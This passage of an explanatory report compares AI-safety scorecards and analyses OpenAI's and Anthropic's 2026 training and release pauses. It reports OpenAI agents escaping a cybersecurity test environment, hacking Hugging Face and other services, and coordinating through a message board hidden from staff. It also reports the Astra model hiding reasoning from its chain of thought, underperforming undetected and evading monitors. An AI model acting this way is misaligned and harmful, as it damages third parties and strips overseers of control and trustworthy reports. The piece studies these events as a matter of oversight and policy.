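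A company's score also depends on how much work it puts into taking part. Seven companies prepared their own reports, half as many as the year before, and they tended to score higher than the other six, for which the researchers gathered the evidence. After seeing their first scores, companies could correct the record or disclose more, and this raised the average by almost ten points. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined to take part and have no score.

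| Company | Safety index, 2026 (A = 4.0) | White House indicators met by end of 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80% | 26 to 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | 26 to 46 |
| Google | 2.01 | 77% | 26 to 46 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67% | 26 to 46 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Did not sign | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Did not sign | 26 to 46 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Did not sign | 14 |
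| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Did not sign | 26 to 46 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Did not sign | Below 20 |
| IBM | Not graded | 53% | 95 |

A company's performance on one scorecard may be a poor guide to its performance on another. IBM tops the transparency index by a wide margin, but it met only about half of the White House indicators and had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

### What the scorecards reward

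All of these scorecards rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. A careful company that publishes little can score no better than a careless one, and a company can improve its score by writing a document without changing a product. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are true. Relying on published information is a particular problem for the White House study because only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company may have fulfilled the others without saying so publicly.

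One reply is that the public cannot rely on safety work it cannot check. Biddle and colleagues' argument about silence applies here because these companies advertise their commitments. Secrecy is easiest to defend for security, where details could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had publicly met each of their security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

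The safety index also considers evidence beyond published promises, including lawsuits, reported incidents and models' results on safety benchmarks. Its reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. Other groups test safeguards directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the protections on two of four leading models could be defeated for under $300 each. It is harder to pass such tests with a written policy alone, but they measure a product's protections and cannot show which institution, if any, was responsible for them.

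Another objection is that the graders have views on policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The index's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that policy and still have excellent safety procedures.

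These two indicators are unlikely to determine the ranking. They are two of the ten indicators in one of six areas, so a reviewer who weighted the ten equally would give them together a thirtieth of the overall grade. The reviewers' opinions could affect the grades more in areas such as control of future systems, where a grade depends on how dangerous the reviewer expects AI to become. The institute publishes its evidence, so critics can grade the companies themselves. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see whether reviewers who are less worried about AI would have ranked the companies differently.

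Agreement between scorecards offers only limited reassurance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top three places in both the safety index and the White House study. But the graders used many of the same public documents, which large companies have more staff to write. The White House study and the transparency index also share two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He took responses from more than half of the companies as a sign that they cared. Scorecards seem able to change what companies publish. During the 2024 transparency index, each company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. Showing that a grade had changed a model or delayed a release would take evidence from inside a company. Companies may also be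 losing interest, since xAI did not answer the safety survey this time and participation in the transparency index has halved.

### Why Mistral came last

Mistral, a French company, received the lowest grade in the safety index. The Future of Life Institute called this "European dissonance", because the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety.

The grade does reflect some real weaknesses. Two years after the Seoul summit, Mistral had not published the framework it had promised. Its models did badly on safety benchmarks, and reviewers found its leaders dismissive of severe risks. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the missing framework alone would move the odds that Mistral has a binding safety policy from even to 3 to 1 against.

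Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its customers can adapt these models and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair objection to any indicator based on the assumption that the developer controls how people use its model. But customers can also remove safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

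Open weights also don't explain Mistral's low transparency score. The model that Wan and colleagues assessed, Mistral Medium 3, did not have open weights, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points from the year before. IBM and AI21 Labs both released the weights of their assessed models and were among the top three. A company that releases its models' weights can also publish a safety framework.

The index grades companies' practices, not the total risk from their models, so Mistral's last place does not mean that its models are the most dangerous. A less capable model with weak safeguards may do less harm than a more capable one with better safeguards. Mistral also finished only 0.14 points behind DeepSeek, less than half the distance between a D and a D+, so slightly different weights could have reversed their order.

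The result is even weaker evidence about European regulation. Mistral was the only company from the EU in the index, and the institute chose companies partly to include every major region. The AI Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that sell models in the EU, so comparing companies by headquarters does not separate regulated companies from unregulated ones. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

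Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office an unredacted safety framework. Officials there should therefore be able to see whether Mistral has a serious unpublished framework or none at all, which the index's reviewers could not determine.

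## Two pauses in 2026 as test cases

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced costly delays in 2026. Such delays are better evidence that an institution works than a published policy is. OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer, after its models attacked Hugging Face, and then slowed its work on Astra. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model and disclosed that it had stopped putting new frontier models on general release. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its implied promise to pause.

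### What OpenAI stopped and when it restarted

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment for a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about.

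OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and in three other posts between August 7 and September 3.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the attack | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet |
| The weeks after the attack | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
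| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the largest run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

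Much of OpenAI's work continued throughout the pause, including smaller training runs and work on products. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more secure way for models to run code, then decided case by case which research could resume. It said on September 1 that the largest run was for future versions of Astra, so holding that run back probably did not delay the version that went on sale two days later. OpenAI did say it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot measure the delay.

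OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of idle training runs. Monitoring is a continuing expense, because automated systems now check what models do and how they reason during training. These systems use roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference they monitor (inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting it). If inference made up half the computing power used in a training run, monitoring all of it would add about 10% to the run's total.

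### What the framework required at the Critical level

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But it was still rewriting the document on August 18, eleven days after its warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

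On August 7, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls, and it continued some that did. Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If describing stricter controls in a blog post was enough, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it could have begun. If OpenAI needed a written standard that someone could check the controls against, it should have stopped all development of Astra until it had one. On September 1, it set out aims for its safeguards, including that they must "robustly prevent" malicious use, but it did not set a measurable level that they had to reach.

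OpenAI's early action did follow the framework, which calls for extra safeguards on models that the company forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI began restricting Astra 25 days before it confirmed the rating.

It then justified the release by pointing to Astra's safeguards and behaviour. In simulated tests based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But Astra did worse than earlier models in the British AI Security Institute's simulations, so its good behaviour in OpenAI's tests may not carry over to other situations.

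The monitoring also has a weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. Still, the company had used part of the pause to expand its monitoring, and the model it then released was harder to monitor than the previous one.

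### The incident, the framework and outside pressure

The attack on Hugging Face clearly caused the first stoppages. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but by its own account it stopped the riskiest research immediately after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The staff member was speaking at a security conference in the week of the Astra announcement, before OpenAI announced its finding about the model.

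The attack also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on the uses the company considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

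The rules that apply to Astra but not to equally risky work with older models show the framework's separate effect. After August 7, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and evaluation. It also required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, although it applied the same security to other cyber-related work. When it released the model, it at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

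It is less clear that the framework would have had this effect without the attack. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it chose the less demanding interpretation of an ambiguous safeguard requirement. It interpreted an uncertain test result more strictly six months later, but by then its agents' break-in was public.

Outside pressure probably mattered too, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. The company was also preparing to go public, and several senior safety staff had left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. European regulators probably did not cause the summer pause, since the AI Office sent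 its first formal requests for information on August 24, six days after OpenAI disclosed the pause.

### What Anthropic announced in November

On August 14, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he changed his view because AI systems were getting better at building their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack had also influenced OpenAI's leadership.

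On November 10 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based partly on what it expected from future models. METR's researchers had just found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

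Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation on frontier AI and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. News reports often conflated these steps. For example, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reported a six-week delay to a model's release, but Amodei had described a six-week delay to the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

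| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| General release of new frontier models | No fixed period | Its misuse classifiers reach the standard it thinks more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No period given | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

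The pause on general release affects models that Anthropic has already trained or nearly finished, while the delay to pretraining affects one that does not exist yet. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can keep using the current models. Because the pause covers only general release, Anthropic can still give a new model to selected partners.

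Amodei said Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to alignment, security and similar work. Dozens had already moved. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. The wait gives testers time to find hidden faults in a model before it influences later ones. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry as a whole, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

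### Whether Anthropic's policy required the pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy almost certainly did not require the delay to pretraining. The policy commits the company to a delay only if it has a clear lead or if every comparable rival has contained the risk. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. It would also struggle to argue that every rival had contained the risk, because several companies' models had escaped from their tests over the summer.

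Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. He said that no particular safety or security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Either delaying or carrying on would have been consistent with the policy.

The policy is more likely to have influenced the pause on general release. If the inadequate classifiers covered biology, releasing a more capable model would have gone against Anthropic's plan to maintain its biological safeguards whatever its competitors do. The automated system that Anthropic built to find ways around its filters may have helped show that the classifiers were inadequate, but no public evidence confirms this.

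If the old policy were still in force, Anthropic might have had to pause sooner or argue publicly that it did not need to. Its declaration on November 10 would have started a dispute over whether its safeguards matched its models. Under the new policy, its leaders could decide what to pause, for how long, and how much progress was enough.

### What Anthropic's critics say

Some critics say the main problem is that Anthropic is helping to drive the race it warns about, and that the delay does not address this. Days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over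 safety, spoke to them.

Amodei's defence is that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top". He said he had told new recruits to explain to the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and that those companies then became more interested in the practices. He accepted that leading also speeds up the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

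Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds to this admission by arguing that if Anthropic can raise standards from second place, it has less reason to be first. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate", so persuading others to match it would not justify the acceleration. The disagreement depends on how much other developers would slow down if Anthropic did, and six weeks will probably be too short to find out.

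The delay is also small compared with Anthropic's acceleration. If the company made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at twice the previous year's pace for the other 46, it would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. The real loss will be smaller, because research continues while pretraining is on hold. Amodei called six weeks substantial given how close the leading companies are. It may well be substantial for Anthropic's competitive position, but it does little to slow the development of the technology.

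### Applying the five tests

Both companies seem to have given something up by pausing. OpenAI lost weeks of training and took on a lasting monitoring expense. Anthropic lost time, postponed some launches and moved staff away from building models. But Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the announcement. Its prospectus implies about 17 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $250 billion to its value. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and Anthropic could not have known how the market would respond. Even so, the rise makes it harder to call the delay a financial sacrifice.

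OpenAI changed decisions it had already made when it stopped work under way and held back a planned run. Anthropic says it moved pretraining from November to January, which is probably true. But large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, and a schedule from October would be better evidence than a statement made after the date had slipped.

Neither company was following a detailed rule set in advance. OpenAI had already defined the Critical level, but it worked out the safeguards that level required only while Astra was in development. Anthropic had even more discretion. It has not published a score that its classifiers must reach before general release resumes, or a list of results that would let pretraining begin in January.

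Outside assessors now work inside both companies and may be able to verify parts of each company's account. METR's staff, for example, could check whether Anthropic has started pretraining and how its classifiers perform. But neither company has published records of its training runs, so the public has to rely largely on the companies' own announcements to know what they stopped. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's staff "are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from its risk reports.

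There has been more time to see whether OpenAI's changes last. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, still listed isolated test environments, alignment tests before internal use and close monitoring among its safeguards. In September, OpenAI had also proposed a more formal procedure, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Each frontier reinforcement learning run would need a written argument that it was safe, and a colleague outside the work would look for flaws in that argument and write a dissenting report. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, could then each veto the run. Training would stop automatically if staff did not respond to a high-priority alert in time.

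OpenAI said it was already implementing these recommendations. If it follows through, the summer's emergency measures will become permanent veto powers, though still held only by OpenAI executives. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), the company announced another pause in training its latest models on September 29. If that single report is accurate, OpenAI was willing to pause training more than once.

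Anthropic's pause was only days old in early December. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay to pretraining if it is not satisfied by January. He also wants a law that would block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Such a law would turn a pause that Anthropic's leaders chose, and can still end, into an obligation for all developers.

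### What best explains each pause

OpenAI's summer pause is good evidence that the company will stop some training when its systems have visibly failed, but only moderate evidence that its framework constrains what it does. The attack caused the immediate stoppages and probably much of the two-week pause. The framework seems to have made OpenAI stricter with Astra than it would otherwise have been, and it gave staff an agreed category for a result they might have argued over for weeks. But OpenAI did not mention a decision by its Safety Advisory Group or its board's Safety and Security Committee in its four posts, and nothing in them shows that anyone outside management could have prolonged the pause.

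A sceptic could explain all of this as repair work. OpenAI's agents had broken out of its research systems, and any company would stop the affected work until it had fixed those systems, if only to avoid lawsuits and another scandal. On this view, the framework gave a respectable name to a shutdown that engineers would have ordered anyway. This explains the first weeks very well, but it explains less well why OpenAI added further restrictions to Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. If any Astra work had passed the security checks introduced after the attack and then had to stop again on August 7, the framework changed what OpenAI was doing. Internal records could show whether that happened.

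Anthropic's pause looks more like a decision by its leaders than a result of the company's institutions. They chose to delay although their policy let them continue. That choice is some evidence of their intentions, but weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under different leaders, or if a rival released a much better model in January.

The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic was protecting its reputation and trying to shape the law. It had lost the trust of many safety researchers, a group it recruits from, and Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority after winning the House of Representatives in November. Amodei openly described Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of the principles he wanted in legislation. The measures could still be sincere, and some of his proposals would be costly for Anthropic. For example, he opposes letting a federal law block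 stricter state laws, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulations.

What Anthropic does in January should help to separate these explanations. If it publishes the results that persuaded it to begin pretraining, or extends the delay while a competitor moves ahead, the pause will look like a real safety decision. If it begins pretraining after exactly six weeks and gives only a general assurance that safety has improved, there will be a stronger case that the pause was a public relations exercise.
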